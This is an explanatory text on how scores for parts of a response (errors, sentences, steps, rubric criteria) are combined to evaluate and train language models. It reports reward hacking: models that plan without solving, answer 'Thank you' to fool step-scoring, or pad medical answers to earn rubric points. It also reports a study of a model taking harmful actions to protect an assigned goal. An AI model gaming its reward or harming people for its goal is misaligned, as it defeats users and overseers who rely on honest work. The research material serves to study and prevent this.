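Practice has since moved toward longer texts. For the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the organizers gave systems whole documents of several paragraphs and chose more difficult material than before. According to their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, professional annotators judged the results using MQM for two language pairs and a newer method, error span annotation, for the rest. In error span annotation, an annotator highlights errors, marks each as minor or major, and then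 gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100.

The annotator first highlights specific faults, then gives an overall score without using a formula or fixed penalties. They can therefore decide that three small errors hardly matter or that a single one ruins the passage. Annotators often disagree about exactly which words to highlight.

### What overall ratings missed in 2023

Researchers studying language models have also worked backwards from overall ratings to estimate how much each kind of error counted. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Most of the texts came from four language models of the time. Another group recorded which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then looked for the weighted sum of errors that best predicted the overall ratings.

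Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. False statements and misrepresentations of information in the request counted for much less. Harmful content had no measurable weight, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any, too few to show how much raters cared about it. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people rely on what is easy to check. Independent annotators agreed well about refusals (a score of 0.94) and less well about factual errors (0.64).

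The study can't show whether the raters were adding, because the researchers assumed a weighted sum in their analysis. It does give evidence that people's opinions of the whole affect their scores for the parts. As a check on attention, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression and then find errors to match it. If so, the scores for the parts already contain a judgment of the whole, and adding them up counts that judgment several times.

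Confident wording had the opposite effect. The researchers instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Ordinary annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), though this could partly be because better answers sound more confident. The models are now obsolete, but a confident tone can still affect how a person scores every claim in a text. Splitting the text into claims doesn't remove this bias if the annotator can still detect the tone.

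### Adding goals and harms

Language models now do much of the judging, so it also matters how they combine considerations. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether the choices of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fit an additive rule. The parts here are features of a decision rather than pieces of text. The model had a goal it could achieve only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the 18 harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

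The researchers first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used its answers to place each goal on a scale of importance and each harm on a scale of severity. They then asked it to choose between doing the harm and losing the goal in all 252 combinations. They measured its preference from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted this formula:

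preference for harm = constant + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm

To test a formula, they fitted it to some of the combinations and predicted the others. R² is the share of the variation in those other cases that the predictions accounted for:

| What the prediction uses | R² |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 0.234 |
| Severity of the harm | 0.302 |
| Both, added together | 0.558 |
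| Both, with an interaction between them | 0.592 |
| A separate number for each goal and harm, added together | 0.810 |
| The same, with a simple interaction | 0.888 |

Adding the two factors predicts much better than using either alone, but it leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. More than half of that unexplained variation seems to be additive too, because giving every goal and harm its own number raises R² to 0.810. This suggests that particular goals and harms influence the choice in ways their places on the two scales don't capture. A simple interaction explains some of the rest, and the remainder may be noise or more complicated interactions.

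Even this degree of additivity depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale, the same increase in a goal's importance always has the same effect, but an increase that raises the model's probability of choosing harm from 50% to 88% would raise a probability of 98% to only 99.7%.

The result also comes from one fairly old model choosing between two letters. When Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, the model's preferences moved toward refusal by a roughly constant amount, as an additive rule would predict. Its behavior as an agent in a simulated mailbox was harder to predict. It took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when it had all the facts and knew that only this action would save its goal, but in only 2.8% when it had to find the facts and work out the action itself. In 84% of the latter runs, it neither took the harmful action nor declined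 to, so refusal doesn't explain most of the drop.

A sum can also have a high R² and still miss an interaction that matters to an editor. The best-fitting sum for the four values in the warfarin example has a constant of −1.75 and adds −2.5 for the recommendation of ibuprofen and +8.5 for the warning. Its R² is 0.865, which is easy to achieve with three adjustable numbers and only four responses. Jaipersaud and Creager's test on unseen cases is much harder to pass. Despite its high R², the fitted sum ranks the warning alone, at 6.75, above the complete answer, at 4.25, although the complete answer is better.

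## What happens when a model is trained on scores for parts of its response?

A sum that ranks the warfarin warning above the complete answer does little damage when it is only used to analyze ratings. If a developer uses it as a reward, training keeps changing the model's responses as long as the changes raise the score. The model can then score higher without doing better at what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Training is therefore a harder test of an aggregation rule than grading is, because the model's responses can change to fit the rule.

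In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, and the algorithm makes each token more or less likely depending on how the response scored. This requires credit assignment, which means dividing credit or blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it. With a single score for the whole response, every token gets roughly the same credit. With scores for parts, the usual method adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response and compares this sum, called the return, with the return the algorithm expected. A sentence therefore gets credit for the scores that come after it as well as its own.

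### Separate rewards for separate errors

The approach goes back to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, whose researchers trained a small model to write paragraph-long answers from reference passages. People marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers used the marks to train three reward models. One checks each stretch of text between commas or semicolons for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, giving +1 if it finds none and −1 otherwise. Another does the same for factual errors in each sentence. The third scores the whole answer for completeness. The total is a weighted sum:

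reward = 0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factual scores) + 0.3 × (completeness score)

A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, then explains in a second sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.8, and completeness adds 0.3, for a total of +0.9. A reward model for whole responses gives the same answer −0.35. The second sentence is true but doesn't support the false claim it is meant to explain, and a score for its truth alone misses this. The sentence scores do show where the false claim is, and replacing it with a true one would raise the total by 1 point.

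On 200 test questions, people found the new model's answers more complete than those of a model trained on whole-response preferences in 19.5% of cases, and less complete in 9.5%. The new answers also contained fewer errors of the other two kinds. The new model had a smaller advantage in overall quality, winning 30.5% of comparisons and losing 24.5%, with the rest tied. That difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance. Even a draw would be a respectable result, though, because the other model was trained on exactly this kind of overall judgment.

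The rewards also competed with one another, so their weights determined what kind of answer the model learned to write. When the researchers dropped the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the passages, because each accurate sentence adds 0.5 to the score whether or not the reader needs it. Without the factual reward, the answers were short, direct and often invented. Even halving the weight on relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2, made answers 46% longer and raised the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted from 76% to 86%.

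A second experiment shows more clearly that scoring by parts can help. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language, using a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward for the complete text, while the other received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity since the sentence before. The sentence rewards telescope, so they add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. The most toxic of four samples scored an average of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the single reward and 0.081 after training on the sentence rewards.

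Since the totals match, the improvement can't come from a better definition of a good response. It probably comes from placing the reward next to the sentence responsible for it. The method also doesn't assume strict additivity, because the classifier evaluates each sentence together with everything before it.

### Splitting one score among sentences

A developer whose reward model scores only whole responses may still want to reward sentences differently. *S2T-RLHF*, a method from July 2026, divides the response's score among its sentences, then each sentence's share among its tokens, without changing the total.

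To estimate how much each sentence matters, the method deletes one word from it, up to three times with different words, and records how the reward model's score for the whole response changes. From these changes it calculates an influence vector, a list of numbers that describes how shifts in the sentence's meaning affect the score. Let Mᵢⱼ measure how far the vectors of sentences i and j point the same way. A rule from bargaining theory then gives each sentence a weight β and a utility u such that:

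uᵢ = Mᵢ₁β₁ + Mᵢ₂β₂ + … + Mᵢₖβₖ, with uᵢ × βᵢ = 1 for every sentence

If the whole response scores R, sentence i receives:

rᵢ = R × uᵢ ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)

Suppose a response scoring 6 has two sentences whose vectors don't overlap, with M₁₁ = 4 and M₂₂ = 1. The bargaining condition makes the weights 1/2 and 1 and the utilities 2 and 1, so the sentences receive 4 and 2. If both weights were 1, the utilities would be 4 and 1, and the first sentence would receive 80% of the reward rather than two thirds. The method is designed to keep supporting sentences from losing nearly all their credit to one prominent sentence. Within a sentence, by contrast, a small network assigns the tokens shares that add up to one, and it is meant to give the most important tokens the largest shares.

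Unlike Shapley values, these shares are all positive. In the complete warfarin answer, even the recommendation of ibuprofen gets credit, which is reasonable because it slightly improves the answer. But if a good answer contains one bad sentence, that sentence gets credit too, and the model can learn to avoid it only from other responses. Some methods allow negative shares. For example, *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for a final answer among segments of reasoning according to how much each segment changes the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer.

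In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the model trained with S2T-RLHF won 53% of the time against one trained on undivided scores, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. The evidence about which level of splitting helps is mixed. According to GPT-4o mini, the full method beat a version that split the score only among sentences by 54.5% to 35.4%, about the same margin as it had over no splitting. Its margin over a version that varied only the tokens' shares was smaller, which suggests that varying the tokens' shares accounted for most of the improvement. But a separate reward model, used as a judge, ranked the two partial versions in the opposite order.

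The paper's main argument for sentence shares is that they make training steadier. Early in training, the average jump in the quantity that the algorithm optimizes was 0.0113 with undivided scores, 0.0062 with token shares alone, 0.0013 with sentence shares alone, and 0.0010 with both. These averages support the argument, but the spread around each is larger than the average.

The method can't correct a reward model that scores the whole response wrongly, however it divides that score. According to the paper, the method may also work poorly for proofs and computer code, because their steps depend closely on one another.

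### Scoring independent segments

If a user asks for captions for several unrelated photographs, there is no need to divide a single score, because each caption can have its own. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, adapt a widely used training algorithm called GRPO to this situation. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same request and measures how far each one's reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Every token in the response receives this number, which is called its advantage. Kim and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each segment s of each response g:

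advantage(g, s) = (r(g, s) − mean reward for segment s) ÷ standard deviation for segment s

Suppose one response scores 0.8 for its first caption and 0.2 for its second, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.5, so ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Calculating advantages separately for the first and second captions gives the captions that scored 0.8 an advantage of +1 and those that scored 0.2 an advantage of −1.

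Kim and colleagues also derive the error from using the response's single advantage in place of each segment's own. If κ is the correlation between the two advantages, the average squared gap between them is 2 × (1 − κ). For n independent segments that vary equally, κ is 1/√n, so the gap is about 0.85 with three segments and 1.24 with seven. With seven segments, the gap is therefore larger than the average squared advantage, which is 1.

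The experiments covered three kinds of task, in which the segments depended on one another to different degrees:

| Task | Effect of separate advantages, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Captions for 3, 5 or 7 unrelated photographs | Similarity to reference captions rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points, and most with 7 photographs |
| Four questions about a set of charts, with reasoning before each answer | Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.3 points |
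| The same questions, answered directly | Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +0.8 points |
| Captions for the parts of one scientific figure | Better scores for each caption, slightly worse for the whole set |

The chart results come from only 272 test questions, so a one-point change is about three questions, though Kim and colleagues averaged over three training runs. The photograph results are more consistent, improving in all six comparisons.

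The captions for a scientific figure's panels are not independent. The caption for panel (b) may rely on a term explained in the caption for panel (a), and scoring each caption separately does not reward the model for keeping the set coherent. Kim and colleagues therefore tried an equal blend of the single advantage for the whole set and the separate advantages for each caption. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the blend to the single advantage by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points and to the separate advantages by 11.2 to 17.5. The blend can reward connections between captions because half of it comes from a judgment of the whole set.

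### Why adding up step scores failed

The segments of a mathematical solution are its steps, which depend heavily on one another. A process reward model scores each step instead of only the final answer. Developers usually judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step when they use the model to choose the best of many finished solutions, but they usually add up the step scores when they use it for training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch is the main reason training on step scores had so often failed.

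The paper's example is a faulty solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only lay out a plan, and the mistakes come later. The rewards and the first set of returns below come from the paper. The last column applies the paper's replacement for the sum, at the setting used in training.

| Step | Reward | Return with a sum | Return based on the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
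| 1 (planning) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Each score is sensible on its own, but the rewards for this wrong solution add up to +2.54. Training on the sum makes the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the correct ones. The model can raise its total most easily by planning and never solving anything.

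Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its worst step. That step and everything leading up to it receive the lowest reward as their return, and later steps receive zero because they no longer affect the minimum. In practice, they get close to this by transforming the rewards and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T))

The fraction gives lower rewards larger weights. As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest reward, so the transformed rewards add up to the minimum. With T = 0.1, step 7 in the example gets 82% of the weight and step 5 gets 15%.

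They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on five sets of competition-level problems:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, added up | About 30% after 80 updates |
| Step scores, worst step | 49.3% |
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.3% |
| Worst step, plus correctness of the final answer for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

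Training with the sum collapsed at update 25, and giving the model some correct final answers as well did not prevent this. Training on the worst step reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many updates. The table gives its final accuracy as 49.3%, but the average of the five scores behind that figure is 48.3%, the same as for training on final answers. Nearly all of the further gain from combining the two rewards, shown in the last row, comes from one set of problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On two other base models, combining the rewards added only 2 to 3 points. These caveats do not weaken the case against the sum, which left the model worse than it had been at the start.

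Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- The model plans without solving. The sum causes this by paying for each high-scoring planning step.
- The model writes the entire solution as one enormous step. This happened when the researchers compared each step's reward with the average reward per step in other responses, a comparison that penalizes solutions with more steps.
- The model doesn't attempt a solution at all and writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score without knowing that nothing will follow.

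Taking the minimum does not prevent the last kind of hacking, because a missing solution contains no bad step and so its minimum is high. Omissions cause the same difficulty for fact-checkers. Every run that used only step scores eventually ended in this hacking, although the worst-step rule postponed it to update 270 in the main experiment. (The accuracies in the table come from the best version saved during each run.) Checking the final answer for 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to stop it, because a response like "Thank you" always fails that check.

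Cheng and colleagues compared ways of combining scores for correctness, so their result counts against adding up those scores but doesn't show that every sum of step rewards would fail. The planning steps raised the total reward because each received a positive score for being correct, whether or not it brought the solution closer. If the reward for each step were instead the change in the estimated chance of success, the rewards would form a telescoping sum, and ten more planning steps that left the chance unchanged would add nothing.

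### Learning which step was weakest

Having people score each step is expensive. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model using only the correctness of final answers. Their model estimates the probability that each prefix of a solution contains an error. Since a chain of reasoning is wrong if any step in it is wrong, the natural estimate for the whole solution is the highest of these probabilities.

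When the researchers trained a model this way, it learned to judge only the last prefix and gave meaningless scores to the others. The last prefix is the complete solution, so it contains everything needed to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the maximum gave the model no reason to look for the error any earlier. They therefore used a weighted average in which likelier errors count for more:

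estimate = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/α) ÷ (exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(pₙ/α))

The estimate is close to the maximum when α is small and approaches the plain average as α grows. Suppose the four prefixes of a solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.89 when α is 0.2 and 0.65 when α is 1. Nobody has to label the step that caused the error, because the weights are calculated from the probabilities. Training adjusts those probabilities until the model's estimates match the correctness of the final answers.

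The main experiments set α to 1, which gives even a certainly wrong prefix only 2.7 times the weight of a certainly correct one. Despite its name, the method worked well with a rule about as close to an average as to the weakest link. Higher values of α helped on difficult problems, where solutions contain many errors, and hurt on easy ones. On a training set built from human labels, the best value was 0.2, and the resulting model nearly matched one trained on the label for every step.

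On ProcessBench, the error-finding test, the method scored 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the next best method trained on the same base model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.6, compared with 30.9. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts, which slightly favors their method. Nikulkov's running score, also trained only on final answers, did better on this test, though the two methods were not compared in a controlled study.

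When used to choose the best of several solutions, the method averaged 55.2% accuracy, one point above the next best method. Jia and colleagues did not use their scores as a reward for training another model, so we don't know how well the scores would resist reward hacking. They also point out that a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, in which case the method learns from a wrong label.

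### Revising one span at a time

People can also mark parts of a response as bad without scoring them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The model that had written the response then revised it from left to right, one disliked passage at a time. This produced 1,303 revisions from 277 responses. Each revision gave a training pair in which the later version was preferred.

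The annotators agreed only moderately about which of two responses was better, with a kappa of 0.47. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) They had negligible agreement about which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't read this as disagreement about quality, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, and one might leave a sentence unmarked but still accept another's complaint about it. Annotators for the 2023 work on fine-grained reward models also rarely chose the same boundaries for an error, but they agreed fairly well about whether a given sentence contained one.

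CH-Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different kinds of pairs. People then compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Training pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Two separate responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| Original and version with one passage revised | 1525 |
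| Original and fully revised version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The last method's 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons means it wins about 73% of the time. The lead is uncertain because the human judges made only 263 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. An AI judge that made 2,898 comparisons found a larger lead. Marking passages as well as ranking the responses took annotators only 9% longer than ranking alone.

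The step-by-step pairs were not clearly better than the pairs with a fully revised version, since the 22-point difference is well within the uncertainty. So most of the gain seems to come from training on a much improved response, rather than from showing the model each change separately. In ordinary comparisons, the two responses are good and bad in different ways, and the better one may still have most of the faults an annotator would have marked.

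This training used feedback about parts without adding it up. Each pair consists of two complete responses that differ mainly in one place, so it shows the effect of a change in a particular context, much as a marginal contribution does. The researchers assumed that each revision was an improvement, but they doubt that this is always true. A version halfway through the sequence may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and worse than the version before it. If an annotator wants British spelling and the model corrects one word at a time, the early revisions contain a mixture of spellings that nobody wants, and training teaches the model to prefer it. CH-Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the model adjust the surrounding text. Even so, one standard training method sometimes broke down completely on the step-by-step pairs.

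### When to add and when to take the minimum

Adding scores makes sense when the parts of a response answer separate requests and a failure in one doesn't make the others less useful, as with captions for unrelated photographs. Taking the lowest score is better for a proof or a calculation, where nine correct steps don't make up for a false one. Some tasks need both rules. If a student asks for solutions to ten separate problems, we can score each solution by its worst step and then add the ten scores.

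The choice between adding step scores and taking the lowest one also affects how much the model writes. When developers add the scores, a model can raise its total by padding the response with steps that score above zero, so they should give no credit for steps that make no progress. Taking the minimum can encourage a model to stop early, because another step can never raise the score. Developers who use it therefore need a separate reward for finishing the task. Taking the minimum also penalizes a model too heavily for a mistake it notices and corrects, unless the scoring treats the corrected step as repaired.

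Neither rule works for the warfarin answer. The sum and the minimum of its sentences' standalone values are both below zero, so training on either would teach the model that it is better to give no answer. In advice, one sentence often qualifies or corrects another. It is then safer to reward each sentence for how much it changes the score of the text so far, or to compare complete answers that differ in one sentence. Both methods still show where an answer went wrong, but they depend on a judge who can read the sentences together.

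## What happens when quality is scored as a sum of separate criteria?

A judge can read an answer as a whole and still score it by parts, if the parts are criteria that the whole answer meets or fails. Developers write such criteria into a rubric when no program can check an answer, as with medical advice. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and a formula, most commonly a weighted sum, combines its verdicts into one score.

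### Points for each criterion

Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Let sᵢ be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion applies to the response and 0 if not. For a rubric with m criteria, the usual score is:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Faults can push the total score below 0, so graders often clip it to the range from 0 to 1, which can give a dangerous answer the same score as an empty one.

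Here is an invented rubric for the user on warfarin who has a headache, with the verdicts on two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests paracetamol | 4 | Met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends rest | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends drinking water | 3 | Not met | Met |
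| Score | 20 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 |

The long answer scores higher even though it leaves out the warning this user most needs. Making the warning worth more than 10 points would put the short answer ahead, but adding a few minor criteria could put it behind again.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a benchmark for cancer care, includes a response graded on seven criteria worth 100/7 points each. A partly met criterion earned half its points, an omission earned nothing, and an error subtracted half the criterion's points. The response met one criterion, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. A response that met three, omitted three and made an error on the seventh would get the same score.

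Much of the research on rubrics uses HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models as well as test them. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and the researchers compared two ways of using them. In the first, a judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and a formula added the weights of those it met: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. In the second, the judge read the same list and gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10.

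Training on the overall rating gave the best results, beating training on ratings from a judge with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench. The rubric was therefore useful even when its points weren't added up. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums could be brittle but were easier to interpret, and they left the choice between the two methods to developers.

### Higher scores and worse answers

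*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested how much the rule for combining criteria matters by changing the rule while keeping the criteria the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions that typically had 20 to 30 criteria each. They then scored the model out of 100 on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its HealthBench score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

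| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Full method: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

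After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

A language model sorted each list of criteria into two to five groups that followed the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and planning tests. An answer earned the combined weight of a group's criteria if it met all of them, and nothing otherwise. Grouping the criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost.

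Grouping criteria changes how much the score rises when an answer meets one more of them. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. Under a plain sum, each adds 0.05, whatever else the answer does. Now suppose four of them form a group that scores only if all four are met, and the model meets each one independently with some fixed probability. Meeting one of them then adds, on average, the group's weight of 0.2 multiplied by the chance that the other three are also met. If the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, this is 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.146. If it meets each of them 30% of the time, it is 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.005. A model therefore gains very little from meeting one easy criterion in a group it usually fails.

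The full method also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the expected tests | 36 |
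| Communicating clearly | 20 |

The method still adds up the groups' scores, so an answer that fails to send this patient to urgent care loses 59 of 233 points and can still score 75%. Explaining the possible causes earns twice as many points as recognizing the emergency, because each group carries the combined weight of its criteria. This may partly explain why the full method stayed 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to adding scores across groups, which still rewards extra material.

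One overall rating did just as well as the full method, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group, so the results don't show that an all-must-hold rule is best. None of the better rules scored a criterion by itself and added it to the rest.

### What earns a point

The researchers also looked for the problem in the reward itself, before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much the reward changed, on a 100-point scale:

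| Edit | Criteria summed | Same criteria, grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, removing an answer's most important advice and adding the name of a disease could raise its score by about 6 points. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming things, but no rule heavily penalized the missing advice, and even the full method lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

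Excess length seems to explain little of the fall in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length during training made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, dropping duplicates and penalizing unnecessary tests left it at 25.3. A penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was so strong that coverage hardly improved.

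Both judges found that training on the sum made answers worse, but they differed on how much. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65). A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the models in nearly the same order. When the judges compared answers without seeing any rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum in 66% of the decided cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. They disagreed about whether the full method had improved on the untrained model, which DeepSeek preferred in 33% of the decided cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

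Some of the gain in reward came from satisfying the judge used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of reward hacking by grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then counting the criteria that only the training judge accepts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made a similar comparison using a relative of its training judge. The share of the doctors' criteria that only this judge accepted rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after training on the sum.

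### Is the list or the sum to blame?

A summed score can reward only what its criteria cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. If this explanation is right, developers should write the missing criteria rather than change how the scores are combined.

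*Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision, which discourages unnecessary material. With the standard reward, answers met 15.0 percentage points more of the criteria for what to include, but 3.2 points fewer of the criteria for what to avoid. With the precision reward, the gain on what to include was nearly as large, and answers also met 5.7 points more of the criteria for what to avoid.

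The September experiment also contains evidence for this view. In one version, the researchers added one criterion to every list: the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person who asked. They gave it as much weight as an average group in the full method. Appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as high as grouping had raised it. The researchers left this criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as what the doctors' criteria measure. Still, the result shows that a better list of criteria can recover about as much of the lost appropriateness as a better rule for combining them. The two changes also work together, since adding the criterion to the full method raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

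Another result suggests that the harm depends on how a developer uses the score. The researchers trained the same small model to imitate answers that came with the data, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and matched the full method's coverage, but the model got worse at multiple-choice medical questions. Part of the improvement may come from the quality of the copied answers. But picking the best of six answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a score than training it for 300 steps to raise that score.

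### Where the sum did less damage

The researchers repeated the experiment in three other areas, using four general criteria for appropriateness: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, including only useful material, and separating what is known from what is uncertain. These are the changes from the untrained model:

| Area | Criteria summed | Full method |
|---|---|---|
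| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| General dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Scoring by the sum improved appropriateness only on writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why. In science, a typical criterion requires a derivation, which a model can't satisfy by mentioning a term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers, but for only 37 of 300 medical ones. The science model's answers still became less appropriate because the reward increased for correct material that nobody had asked for.

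DeepSeek's verdict on the science answers depended on the scoring method. When it compared whole answers, it preferred those from the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs. When it scored the same kind of answers on the four criteria, they scored lower than the untrained model's, mainly because they were repetitive or padded. Completeness could outweigh the extra length in the overall comparison, but with separate criteria, padding counted for a quarter of the score however complete the answer was. GPT-5.6-luna also compared whole answers, but it preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the decided cases. An overall verdict can account for how the criteria interact, but judges may disagree about how much each criterion matters.

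Some requests call for breadth. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards thorough surveys of research, the model trained on the sum scored 62.9 and the full method scored 61.1. The full method tended to summarize the main approaches and leave out the rarer ones. If a user wants a complete list, adding up points is as reasonable as it is for captions of unrelated photographs.

### Gates, graphs and products

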